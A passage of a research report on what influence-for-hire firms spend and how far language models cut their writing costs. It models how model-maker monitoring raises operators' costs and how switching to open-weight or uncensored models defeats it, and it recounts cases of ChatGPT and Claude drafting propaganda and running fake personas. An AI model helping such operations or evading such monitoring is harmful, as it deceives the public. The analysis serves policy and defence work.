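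Holt lists other expenses without giving amounts: office rent, rubbish collection, domain names, proxy servers (which hide where a user is), software for managing posts, online videos, activists, and posts bought from other people. Secrecy also cost money. Khusyaynova handled the budgets of a dozen companies, and Concord paid them through about 14 bank accounts, falsely describing the payments as software support, for example. In June 2014, two employees spent three weeks travelling through nine US states to gather intelligence.

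Holt gives no total for salaries. If 500 people each earned the advertised 40,000 rubles a month, the wage bill would have been 20 million rubles, or a third of the budget for February 2017. This estimate is probably too low for the whole payroll, since managers and programmers would have earned more. It is probably too high for writers alone, unless their wages had risen a lot since 2015, because many employees worked in separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance.

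Concord funded the Internet Research Agency as a standing operation, so the agency was not an influence-for-hire firm in the sense used here. Nothing in the court papers suggests that it charged more than its costs.

### What the Social Design Agency's staff produce

SDA is a closer match because it is a private company with a client. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider, uses hacked correspondence between SDA and the presidential administration. It describes a team of hundreds, but that figure includes people from the foreign ministry and elsewhere, not just SDA's employees. The smallest definite figure for SDA's payroll comes from the British government, which in May 2026 sanctioned 49 people for working there. Laine and colleagues note that the 49 included writers, translators and video makers.

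Some of these writers are well qualified. dekoder's *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), a German summary of The Insider's findings, reports that the campaign against Europe recruited former diplomats, along with students and graduates of MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains staff for the foreign ministry. A graduate who can pass for a German journalist presumably expects more than $445 a month. A language model that writes good German could therefore save more on such a writer than on a commenter at Cyber Front Z, but without a published salary the amount can't be estimated.

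*Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes records of "ideologists", eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". One project for Germany and France had a quota of 400 comments on articles, which one person could write in two shifts at Cyber Front Z's pace. Another plan called for 50,000 comments a month across 20 regions of Ukraine. At the same pace, that would take 10 to 13 people and cost about $3,500 to $5,600 a month in wages.

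Eight commentators could not have written the 33.9 million comments that SDA claimed for the first four months of 2024. That would take about 1,400 people, each writing 200 comments a day. At that rate, every comment the eight wrote would have had to appear about 175 times. Either software posted enormous numbers of copies or the firm inflated the figure, as contractors often do, so nobody paid for 33.9 million separate pieces of writing.

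Pictures and video probably cost more than they appear to. SDA claimed to have made 4,641 videos in the same four months, or about 38 a day. According to dekoder, its instructions for fakes include adding objects to real footage, replacing backgrounds, making deepfakes and staging scenes, all of which take longer than writing a 400-character comment.

Some of the work happens offline. Laine and colleagues obtained a report on six operatives who went to Paris in September 2025, spent a day on reconnaissance and left pig heads outside mosques and cultural centres overnight. The operation needed travel, supplies and people willing to risk arrest. SDA's staff then listed the press coverage for the client. They did the same for online work. Lyndell found a folder the firm had compiled for the presidential administration, containing reposts and rebuttals of a false story that a yacht had been bought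 for Ukraine's president. The staff time spent compiling these reports does nothing to reach voters.

Laine and Morozova's account of the 2024 leak includes job titles and quotas but no budget, and the 2026 plan that Khodorkovsky translated sets targets but gives no costs. Any estimate of what SDA spends on each activity therefore has to rely on its staff and output.

### Who paid for Storm-1516's websites?

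Storm-1516 is a Russian operation that spreads invented stories through fake news sites, manipulated videos and a network of influencers. In November 2026 hackers published messages and files from the devices of John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy living in Russia who ran many of the sites. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026), published by the German newsroom Correctiv, reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank, financed Dougan's work.

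In 2022 and 2023 Yuri Khoroshenky, a Russian military intelligence officer who worked at the think tank as cover, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the fake websites' bills. Hock does not give the sums, but the payments show that the sponsor covered the technical upkeep, so Dougan did not have to.

Dougan apparently got little else. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes him as having received "virtually no money" for years of work. When he applied for a Russian residence permit in July 2022, he had to show 165,000 rubles (just under $2,000) in a bank account, and he borrowed 70,000 of it from a friend. Two months earlier, he had posted two links on his Telegram channel as soon as Khoroshenky asked.

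If Dougan's earnings were that small, this part of Storm-1516 spent almost nothing on writing before language models were available. A model could still have helped Dougan write more, but it would have saved the sponsor almost nothing in wages. The influencers may have cost more, but the published findings do not give their fees.

### Why writing was already cheap

Low pay is only part of the explanation. Operators also avoid writing new text when they can use old text again.

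SDA seems to favour one brief, which asks for a comment in the voice of a 38-year-old woman. Laine and Morozova found versions for a German who wants cheap Russian energy, an American who wants to cut military aid to Ukraine and Israel, and a Pole who blames her government for rising food prices. Lyndell and Aronov (2026), in *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, found an Israeli version. SDA also reused its strategy. Its international campaign had four main lines of messaging, and for Israel the firm used the two that made sense there.

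Roughly seven in ten of the texts in the 2026 plan are based on existing material. Leaving aside social media posts and edits to existing pages, the plan's monthly targets add up to about 2,800 texts. Of these, 1,000 are posts by French opposition figures, copied with a link and a screenshot. Another 800 are translations of articles from one of SDA's own sites, and 200 are summaries or reworkings of reports by respected think tanks. The plan also calls for 90 video clips a month, each adapted for six platforms, and counts them as 540.

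Musser considers the objection that a constant cost per post is wrong because copying makes each extra post cheaper over time, and replies that the wage figures already account for copying, since they divide real pay by total expected output, original or not. A commenter expected to post 200 comments a day earns the same wage even if every comment is a copy of the same line.

Copying carries a risk of exposure that the wage bill doesn't include, because repeated text is one of the main ways investigators recognise that accounts belong together. A model that worded every comment differently would remove this clue, so Musser accepts that comparing costs understates the benefit of using one.

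### A budget by activity

No public record divides the whole budget of an influence-for-hire firm by activity. The estimate below for writing and translation combines the Internet Research Agency's wages and budgets with assumptions about a commercial firm:

writing's cost share = (writers' pay ÷ running costs) × (share of their time spent on text) × (running costs ÷ client's payment)

| | Low | Middle | High |
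|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' pay ÷ running costs | 17% | 23% | 40% |
| Share of their time spent on text | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Running costs ÷ client's payment | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| **Writing's cost share** | **5%** | **15%** | **40%** |

The low and middle cases start from the February 2017 budget of 60 million rubles. They assume that writers and translators, paid 40,000 rubles a month, made up half of the 500 staff in the low case and 70% in the middle case. The high case starts from the 2014 budget, half of which was for cash payments, and assumes that four-fifths of that cash went to writers. The headcount, the advertised wage and both budgets are documented. The number of writers, how they spent their time and the profit margin are guesses.

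The low case has a 40% margin. Margins that large are at least possible, since one forum vendor in Recorded Future's test charged more than twice as much as the other to place a story on the same sites. The high case has no profit and fits a sponsor that runs its own comment farm.

The vendors' price lists offer a rough check. A 500-word article cost $45 to $135, and the median fee for placing one was $600, so the text made up 7% to 18% of the combined price. Those percentages fall between the low and middle cases or just above them, though they are based on asking prices for one kind of service.

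The other shares in the middle case are looser:

| Activity | Middle estimate | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and translation | 15% | Internet Research Agency's wage, headcount and budget | Number of writers, their hours and the profit margin |
| Design and video | 15% | SDA's 2026 targets of about 1,700 images and 100 different videos a month | Cost of each item |
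| Accounts and technical upkeep | 15% | Spending on domains, proxy servers and software; payments for Storm-1516's sites | All amounts, including 5% for writers' time spent running accounts |
| Advertising and paid placement | 10% | About 0.6% of Project Lakhta's planned budget in early 2018 | A higher share for firms that have to buy an audience |
| Research and client reporting | 10% | SDA's 24 monitoring staff and its reports to the client | Their pay and hours |
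| Management, offices and security | 20% | Project Lakhta's rent, finance department and many companies | All amounts |
| Profit | 15% | Nothing | The whole figure |

On the middle estimate, the total cost would fall by 15% if writing were free. The saving would be near 5% for a firm that mainly buys advertisements or newspaper stories, and could be lower still for an operation with an unpaid enthusiast like Dougan. It could approach 40% for a comment farm with cheap accounts, no advertising and few managers.

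Advertising is the least certain cost because the documented cases differ so much. Project Lakhta spent less than 1% of its budget on Facebook and Instagram, while Archimedes Group's network spent around $812,000 on Facebook advertisements over seven years. Nobody outside the company knows what share of its costs that was.

One complete monthly budget from Khusyaynova's files would narrow the range a good deal, and a list of salaries by department would replace the guess about the number of writers. The FBI evidently has such budgets, since Holt quotes categories and amounts from them. An itemised request from SDA to the presidential administration would be even more useful because it could also show the firm's margin. Lund University's study of more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents covers the firm's funding, so researchers may already have part of the answer. To find out how much of a writer's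 day goes on writing, they would also need timed records of each employee's work, including the hours spent logging in to accounts and looking for posts to answer.

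## How much do language models save on writing, and can their makers take the saving back?

The fewer people a firm needs to check a language model's drafts, the more of its writing budget the model can save. Musser's 2023 paper was the first public attempt to estimate this saving for text, though Tim Hwang had earlier looked at the economics of faked video and audio. Like Goldstein and colleagues, Musser compares writing posts by hand with reviewing a model's drafts, an arrangement the paper calls a human-machine team.

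### The cost of one post

A person who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs the operator w ÷ L per post. With a language model, the sum becomes:

cost per post = (w ÷ (αL) + IC) ÷ p

Here α, the review speed-up, is the number of times faster a person can prompt for and review a draft than write a post. The reviewer handles αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w ÷ (αL) in wages. IC is the cost of running the model for one draft. The usable rate, p, is the fraction of drafts that the operator can post with little or no editing. A rejected draft costs as much as an accepted one, so dividing the total cost per draft by p gives the cost per usable post.

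The team is cheaper when this cost is lower than w ÷ L. Multiplying both sides by p × L ÷ w gives:

1 ÷ α + (IC × L ÷ w) < p

The term in brackets is small because running a model costs much less than paying a person. If we ignore it, the condition becomes p > 1 ÷ α, or equivalently α > 1 ÷ p. This is the rule of thumb behind Goldstein and colleagues' example.

The middle values of Musser's ranges are a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 handwritten posts an hour, reviewing that is six times as fast as writing, and a running cost of 1 cent per draft. At these values, a post written by hand costs $5.47 ÷ 15, or about 36 cents. With the model, the reviewer must judge 90 drafts an hour, or one every 40 seconds, so each draft costs 6.1 cents in wages and 1 cent to run. If three drafts in four are usable, each post costs 7.1 cents ÷ 0.75, or about 9.4 cents, which saves the operator 74%.

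Nobody knows the true inputs, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges. On average, the model became worth using at a usable rate of 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.51. At a usable rate of 0.75, it saved an average of $3 million over 10 million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The break-even point depends almost entirely on α, while wages and writing speed strongly affect the dollar savings.

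The $3 million average is based on wages at two organisations whose costs differ widely. Ten million comments would cost $700,000 to $1.1 million at Cyber Front Z's rates, so no model could save $3 million on them. The same number of tweets would cost $5.7 million or more at the Internet Research Agency's rates.

Ten million posts is also a very large campaign. Musser estimated from the file sizes of Twitter's published datasets that only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had passed that number between October 2018 and December 2021. The datasets were incomplete, so the true totals were probably higher. But many of the Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran, which involved no writers for a language model to replace.

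### Is 74% believable?

Musser had no measurements of propagandists at work and took the range for the speed-up α, from 2 to 10, from studies of programmers using AI to complete code. The programmers at the high end probably accepted only about a quarter of the suggestions, so combining a speed-up from that end with a usable rate of 75% is generous.

The product αp is easier to check. It is the number of usable posts a person can produce with the model in the time it takes to write one by hand. When the model costs almost nothing to run, the saving is 1 − 1 ÷ (αp). The midpoint case has an αp of 6 × 0.75 = 4.5, and none of the four productivity studies that Musser draws figures from found a gain that large. In one study, programmers got 6% more done. GitHub's study of its own coding assistant implies that programmers using it finished a task 2.27 times as fast. Call-centre workers became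 14% more efficient, and Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that college-educated professionals spent 37% less time on their tasks. These results imply savings of between 6% and 56%.

Two-sentence comments are quicker to judge than computer code, and the studies tested models that are now several generations old. Still, a saving of 74% looks high for 2023. The saving may well be larger than that now, but nobody has timed propagandists using a current model.

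### Prices and drafts in 2026

The cost of running a model has almost disappeared. Musser started from the price of OpenAI's GPT-4, $60 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and allowed for costs ten times higher on an operator's own machines. The website Brain Drip lists MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model from early 2026, at about $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written. At those prices, a 40-token comment written from a 500-token prompt costs about 0.02 cents. If the model first produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the comment would cost about an eighth of a cent. Brain Drip is not an authority on prices, but even if the true figure were several times higher, wages would still make up nearly all the cost.

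Nobody has published how many drafts real operators throw away, so the usable rate is harder to update. In an experiment that Musser cites, GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote a relevant article in 16 of 18 attempts, though a relevant article may still be unusable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) checked whether models' messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned position in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. The best models of early 2024 already got perfect scores. For short political text, a usable rate close to 1 is now a reasonable guess, unless the operator is particular about style.

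The table keeps the midpoint wage, writing speed and review speed-up, and changes the other inputs.

| Way of working | Usable rate | Running cost per draft | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes every post | – | – | 36 cents | – |
| A person reviews drafts, 2023 prices | 0.75 | 1 cent | 9.4 cents | 74% |
| A person reviews drafts, 2026 prices | 0.75 | 0.02 cents | 8.1 cents | 78% |
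| A person reviews drafts, and all are usable | 1 | 0.02 cents | 6.1 cents | 83% |
| Nobody reviews the drafts | 1 | 0.02 cents | 0.02 cents | Over 99% |

Cheaper and better models raise the saving from 74% to 83%, a modest change for three years of very fast progress. Someone still has to read the drafts, and that person's wages don't fall when the model improves.

The savings can be small in dollar terms. The Social Design Agency planned 50,000 comments a month in Ukraine. At Cyber Front Z's wages, an 83% saving on that work would be worth roughly $2,900 to $4,600 a month.

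### When nobody checks the drafts

The large remaining saving comes from removing the human reviewer. At 0.02 cents each, 10 million comments would cost about $2,000. Full automation was already much cheaper than writing by hand in 2023, but Musser thought most operators would still want a person to check quality, except perhaps when they only wanted to distract people.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could do the work alone. Four models, three of them open-weight with 24 to 30 billion parameters, ran on ordinary hardware. They wrote 11,520 replies to discussions from a Reddit debating forum, in the voices of eight political personas, and never refused. Another copy of one of the models graded how well the replies matched the persona's style, tone and politics, typically giving them 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5.

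No human graded the replies. The favorable scores came from one model, which rated replies by several models, including its own. The replies also often missed the requested length. Depending on the model, only 3% to 25% of direct replies to a post came within a fifth of the 300-character target. A reviewer could shorten an overlong comment in seconds, but an automatic system would post it unchanged unless someone had programmed a length check.

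Articles written by language models can contain traces of the operators' instructions. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites belonging to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that Dougan worked for. They used a language model to search for such traces, and it flagged 238 articles (9%) on 50 of the sites. In total, 115 articles contained the writing model's comments on its own work. One ended with a ten-point checklist confirming that the model had condemned Macron and Zelensky, written positively about Putin and removed all mention of other media.

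Probably nobody read that article to the end, because anyone who had would have noticed the checklist. The 9% figure is less certain, because Icard and colleagues did not test their search against human judgements. Some of the 42 articles flagged for stray English may contain ordinary website text, such as an invitation to subscribe by email.

The same figure gives a rough idea of when reviewing is worth the money. At the midpoint wage, checking a short draft costs 6.1 cents. If 9% of drafts are faulty, the operator pays about 68 cents for each fault a reviewer catches. An operator who spent months building a persona would pay that to avoid exposing it. The people behind 84 disposable websites apparently didn't think reviewing was worth it. Articles take longer to check than comments, so each fault would have cost them more to catch. Their mistakes helped researchers reconstruct the editorial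 instructions.

### What the equations leave out

Musser's cost model covers producing text, but not accounts or getting posts seen. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing. If writing is 15% of a firm's budget, cutting writing costs by 83% lowers total costs by about 12%. Cutting them by 37%, the saving in Noy and Zhang's study, lowers total costs by less than 6%.

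The calculation of savings also leaves out the quality of the writing. A model can help a foreign operator avoid the stilted phrases and badly translated idioms that have often exposed fake accounts. Icard and colleagues found plenty of repetition in machine-written articles, though, even if using a model should reduce copying. Nearly 10% of the articles in the Storm-1516 collection shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a similar set from the mainstream press. Giving a model the same instructions thousands of times can produce articles that repeat one another.

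A usable rate measured on one task may not hold for another, since a model that writes good comments may write poor articles. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) estimates the monthly cost of producing ten news articles a day. Human writers would cost about $4,500 ($15 an article). The same articles would cost $9 (3 cents each) on an operator's own copy of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and 30 cents (0.1 cents each) through Google's Gemini service. The model prices do not include paying anyone to check the articles.

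Operators may also spend the saving on more text. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found in *Generative propaganda* (2025) that a propaganda site with ties to Russia produced more disinformation after it adopted generative AI. Some organisations may not want the saving. Musser suggests that a government department whose status depends on the size of its staff has little reason to replace employees with language models, unlike a private firm.

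### Monitoring as a tax on drafts

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers' requests and ban those it catches misusing the model. In Musser's analysis, if each draft has a probability λ of getting an influence operator banned, and each ban costs the operator P, then monitoring adds P × λ to the expected cost of a draft. Musser guesses that regaining access after a ban takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average.

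Musser finds that if the only alternative is writing by hand, an operator would stop using a model that produces usable drafts 75% of the time once the chance of detection reaches about 4% per draft (95% interval: 0.9% to 12%). At that rate, an account is banned after 25 drafts on average. A reviewer who checks 90 drafts an hour would lose an account about every 17 minutes, then spend over an hour replacing it.

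Monitoring has little effect when the detection rate is below about 0.1%. Musser wrote in a summary for CSET, the Georgetown research centre that employed him, that a 10% rate could eliminate the whole $3 million saving but would be "extremely hard to achieve in practice".

Model makers struggle to block this work partly because the requests look ordinary. Williams and colleagues tested 13 models with 2,200 prompts for a British election disinformation campaign, such as a request for a tweet complaining about an MP. Only three models refused more than 10% of the prompts in any category, and models that refused these prompts generally also refused some innocent questions about elections. The researchers admit that much of the material looks harmless. Plenty of people ask for help complaining about an MP, and a single request doesn't show that the answer will appear under an invented name.

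The company could also raise the penalty. If regaining access cost ten times as much, a detection rate of 0.4% would deter the operator as well as 4% did before. Musser mentions requiring new customers to prove they are real people, though such checks would also inconvenience every honest customer.

### A free model next door

Monitoring loses most of its effect once the operator can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, because the operator will switch if monitoring costs more than switching. Suppose 75% of drafts from the company's model are usable, compared with 70% from the open-weight one. At the midpoint values with 2023 prices, a post costs 9.4 cents with the company's model and 10.1 cents with the open-weight one. Monitoring can therefore cost the operator at most the difference, which is just under 0.7 cents per post, or about $67,000 over 10 million posts. A detection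 rate of less than 0.1% per draft is enough to make the operator switch, and improving detection beyond that point has no further effect.

For the same pair of models, Musser reports a much higher maximum, $740,000 on average (95% interval: $44,000 to $3.0 million). The source of this figure is unclear. The paper's own equations give less than $100,000 even when averaged over the full ranges of wages and speeds, and Musser says elsewhere that an open model 90% as good would keep the cost under $250,000. The lower figures are probably right, but even if the higher one is, monitoring takes back at most a quarter of the $3 million saving.

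Musser supposes that an operator could adapt an open-weight model, at a fixed cost of $600, until 85% of its drafts were usable, the same share as for a monitored model. If the detection rate is 0.1%, that spending pays for itself after about 130,000 drafts, which is under three months of the Social Design Agency's plan for Ukraine. An operator with a smaller campaign might stay with the monitored model. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would make sense only above about 410 million drafts, so hardly any operator has a reason to try.

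### How close are open-weight models now?

Estimates of the general gap between open and closed models range from four to ten months. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of capability. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably fairer, since developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen.

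Even a ten-month lag hardly matters for writing a political comment. On Epoch AI's index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores almost 152. An operator can therefore download a far better model than the one whose price Musser used. Ordinary equipment is also enough for many purposes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best systems within about a year.

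Small models have also done well at the writing itself. Hackenburg and colleagues showed 720 short messages from 24 models to a large sample of Americans. Open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the best closed models at the time. Larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and extra size added little once a small model could do both. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, British participants mistook Llama 3's text for human writing 62% of the time and Gemini's 59%. Neither study tested long conversations, where larger models might have a greater advantage.

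Storm-1516 seems to have used open-weight models. Insikt Group, the research arm of Recorded Future, attributed its French articles to uncensored versions of Llama 3 running on the operators' own servers. Icard and colleagues tested this by asking seven models to rewrite the articles. They theorized that a model changes machine-written text less than human text, especially if the text resembles its own. All three Llama models behaved as expected, but so did two Mistral models, one of which showed the strongest effect. All seven models were open-weight, so the test can't rule out a closed one. If Insikt Group is right, the operators were content with small models from 2024 and published the models' mistakes along with the text.

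### Access to models as a chokepoint

CSET lists four conditions for a propagandist to benefit from a language model: the model must exist, the propagandist must have reliable access to it, its output must spread, and the output must affect somebody. Companies control access to the models they sell, but those models are easy to replace for writing short political text. A handful of companies make the strongest models, while dozens of good-enough ones are free to download, and nobody can recall a copy already on an operator's computer. Musser guesses that an operator who loses an account with one of these companies can open another in an hour or two. The operator can also switch models and keep the same staff and fake accounts.

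Restricting access to models is therefore a poor way to limit what influence operations can write. Olejnik reaches a similar conclusion and recommends focusing on detecting and disrupting campaigns and the infrastructure that coordinates them.

Monitoring is still useful, because operators don't always choose the cheapest method. In April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because their operators had connected the accounts to a monitored service and weren't reading the output. Musser suggests that some propagandists may stay with a familiar tool, or give up on language models after a refusal or a ban. Monitoring also lets a company see what its banned customers were trying to do.

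Model makers may find it easier to restrict other jobs, such as hacking, than writing. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A firm that sells hacking as well as fake accounts, as Team Jorge did, would have more reason to want the newest closed model than a firm that sells only comments.

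## What have operators used language models for?

Operators have mostly used language models for work they were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025 update) covers more than 40 networks the company had banned since February 2024, some of them run by hackers and scammers. Again and again, the people behind these networks had fitted AI into their existing routines rather than designing new ones around it.

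Nearly all the evidence comes from reports by model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can read what an operator asked for, and by platforms such as Meta, which can see what the fake accounts posted. Both kinds of company have caught commercial firms running influence operations.

### Firms with paying clients

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped several influence operations, including one run by STOIC, an Israeli firm. According to the public broadcaster KQED, STOIC used AI to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent people and biographies for its fake accounts. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said that every operation in that round had mixed machine-written text with human work. STOIC also had to obtain the accounts. CTech's *Meta shuts down Israeli network pushing AI-generated propaganda in U.S. and Canada* reports that Meta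 removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts while the network was still building an audience.

In its June 2025 report, OpenAI linked a second operation, which it named High Five, to a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators used ChatGPT to analyse posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes, then to write short comments for TikTok and Facebook.

A third operation, Stop News, came from Russia and also looked like the work of a marketing company. OpenAI found the same users producing both advertisements for unlicensed online gambling and propaganda for websites that posed as African and British news outlets. To make short videos, they pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT, asked for a script, had it translated into French, and finished with hashtags and a description meant to rank well in searches. In the most elaborate cases, they cut a Russian script into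 two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video generator.

One of these videos has a caption with "ces" where French needs "ses". ChatGPT's translation did not contain the mistake, so OpenAI thinks somebody transcribed the caption from the audio and nobody who knew French checked it. The firm was apparently publishing in French without a French speaker on the job. Being able to do so is a bigger change for a small contractor than for a state whose foreign ministry employs many linguists.

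OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes what was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. It also used ChatGPT to extract usernames, add links and tidy data for spreadsheets, and asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li".

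### One operator, two models

OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) covers a network of about 150 known accounts on X and Facebook, and probably more. Its operators used OpenAI's API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. The model wrote biographies for the personas, analysed other people's posts, drafted replies in many languages and proofread them. The accounts most often praised Azerbaijan, but also promoted the United Arab Emirates to investors, criticised President Macron in French and discussed cryptocurrency. OpenAI thought this odd mixture might mean that the network was run by a business with several clients.

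OpenAI judged that an operation of A2Z's size would once have needed a large team of trolls. Its size was unremarkable, since Team Jorge had claimed far more personas in 2022. A2Z's advantage was that it could work in different languages and reply to what people had just written. One account joined a Turkish argument about Atatürk and another commented in German on an interview with a far-right politician, which a team of human commenters in St Petersburg would have struggled to do in the same shift.

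The following spring, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described an "influence-as-a-service" operator with clients in several countries and over 100 accounts on the same two platforms. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote the replies and the prompts for image generators. It also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the client's political aims. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. The Hacker News (2025) adds that the operator ran at least four campaigns and kept a structured record of each persona's traits, past activity and themes to keep it consistent.

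Claude took over some of the work of deciding what an account does next, which used to take up staff time. Simple software could already like and share posts by keyword, and Claude added a judgement about each post. Neither report compares Claude's choices with those of a person or a simpler program.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to the same actor as A2Z. Their content is consistent with that link, since both promoted the Emirates as a place to do business and talked to Europeans about energy. The two cases therefore count as one commercial operator that let a model run its personas.

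### Comments as a way to promote other posts

The largest commercial network in the recent reports came from Israel. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts in the network. It targeted eight countries, and Meta thinks it worked for several separate clients. The Citizen Lab believes the network was probably BlackCore's.

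The operation's main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. The operators surrounded them with clusters of automated accounts, which used an AI company's API to write comments suited to each main account's posts. The operators called this "Mother-Child". A post with many comments looks popular, and a platform may then show it to more people.

Clients could already buy comments, and paid mostly for the accounts that posted them. With a language model, each comment costs almost nothing to write and can refer to the post above it, but the operators still need accounts, and this network had 1,259. The operators spent only about $100 on advertising. About 248,000 accounts, an unknown share of them fake, followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts.

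The most ambitious plans belong to GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised its internal documents in August 2025. The documents describe a system for profiling individuals from their online activity and producing messages tailored to them, and they mention work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy had reportedly gathered data on at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied the researchers' account. A firm's own plans are weaker evidence than requests that a model maker has read or accounts that a platform has examined, because the planned product may never have worked as promised. Gathering data on politicians also doesn't show that GoLaxy's messages reached them.

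### Reports for the boss

State operations used the models in much the same way, and some also used them for paperwork. A second Chinese cluster in OpenAI's June 2026 report appeared to have links to the public security system, though OpenAI could not identify the institution. Its users ordered short, colloquial comments in bulk and called their own accounts a "water army". They also had ChatGPT edit work reports and asked it to outline a system for monitoring "key persons" online. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice, mainly on storing data.

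OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes the clearest example, a case OpenAI named Dark Clark, in which Russian operators ran a fake research body for Latin America called the Social Research Center. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign content.

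*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre hired staff in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that their original research made up much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of these fakes spread widely enough to draw official denials. OpenAI gave Dark Clark a 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. It had never before disrupted an operation at that level. It gave A2Z, which used a model at almost every step, a 2.

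Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation in the same report, used seven fake journalists. Antoniuk writes that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, prepare pitches to editors, draft internal reports and produce batches of comments in English and Persian. Russian military intelligence had already used invented journalists before language models existed.

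OpenAI itself remarked that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

Automating paperwork can be worthwhile for a firm even though it doesn't put posts in front of readers. On the middle budget estimated earlier, halving the cost of research and client reporting would save 5% of the total. A more impressive report might also keep a client paying for a campaign that isn't working.

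### The uses by task

| Task | Cases | What the model replaced | Labour saved, or something new? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | STOIC, High Five, A2Z, both Chinese clusters, the Israeli network | Paid commenters and copied text | Mostly labour. Answering each post individually in many languages was previously impractical for a small firm | Strong: model makers read the requests and Meta examined the accounts |
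| Translation | A2Z, Stop News, both Chinese clusters | Translators and staff with foreign languages | Labour for states; new markets for small firms | Strong that it happened, with no measure of the saving |
| Articles | STOIC, Stop News, Bogus Bylines | Staff writers, freelancers and plagiarism | Labour, and better cover | Strong |
| Persona upkeep | A2Z and its successor, the Burke Institute | Staff who ran accounts; actors or stolen photographs | Labour, and possibly new where the model chose each action | Moderate: detailed, but mostly from one operator |
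| Audience research | High Five, BlackCore, GoLaxy | Analysts and manual searches | Labour so far. Messages built on personal profiles would be new | Weak to moderate: one set of observed requests, one tool found on a server, one set of company plans |
| Software | The Chinese company, the Israeli network | Programmers | Labour, and it makes automated commenting easier to set up | Moderate: investigators saw requests for code or its results, but seldom both |
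| Client and internal reports | Dark Clark, Bogus Bylines, both Chinese clusters | Office work | Labour | Strong for states, weaker for commercial firms |

The Burke Institute in the table is an invented think tank, supposedly based in Israel, which Russian operators used to argue that Western countries were losing their sovereignty. On Instagram they invented analysts, journalists and former officials, gave them AI-generated photographs, and then made videos of the same people talking to the camera. Meta calls these "full-stack synthetic personas". They also had biographies, and some of the institute's fictitious authors had papers on real academic hosting sites. An operator could once have hired actors to play these people, but that would have been more expensive, and an actor might have revealed the operation. About 200 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, and about 200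 followed its Facebook pages. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, concluded that AI was accelerating such operations, "if not wholly revolutionizing" them.

Most rows in the table record savings in labour. The uses most likely to be new are commenting and maintaining personas, where a program can now read a post, decide whether to respond and write a suitable reply without anyone checking. Even this is new mainly for small firms, since a large state could have paid people to do it in every language.

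### After the ban

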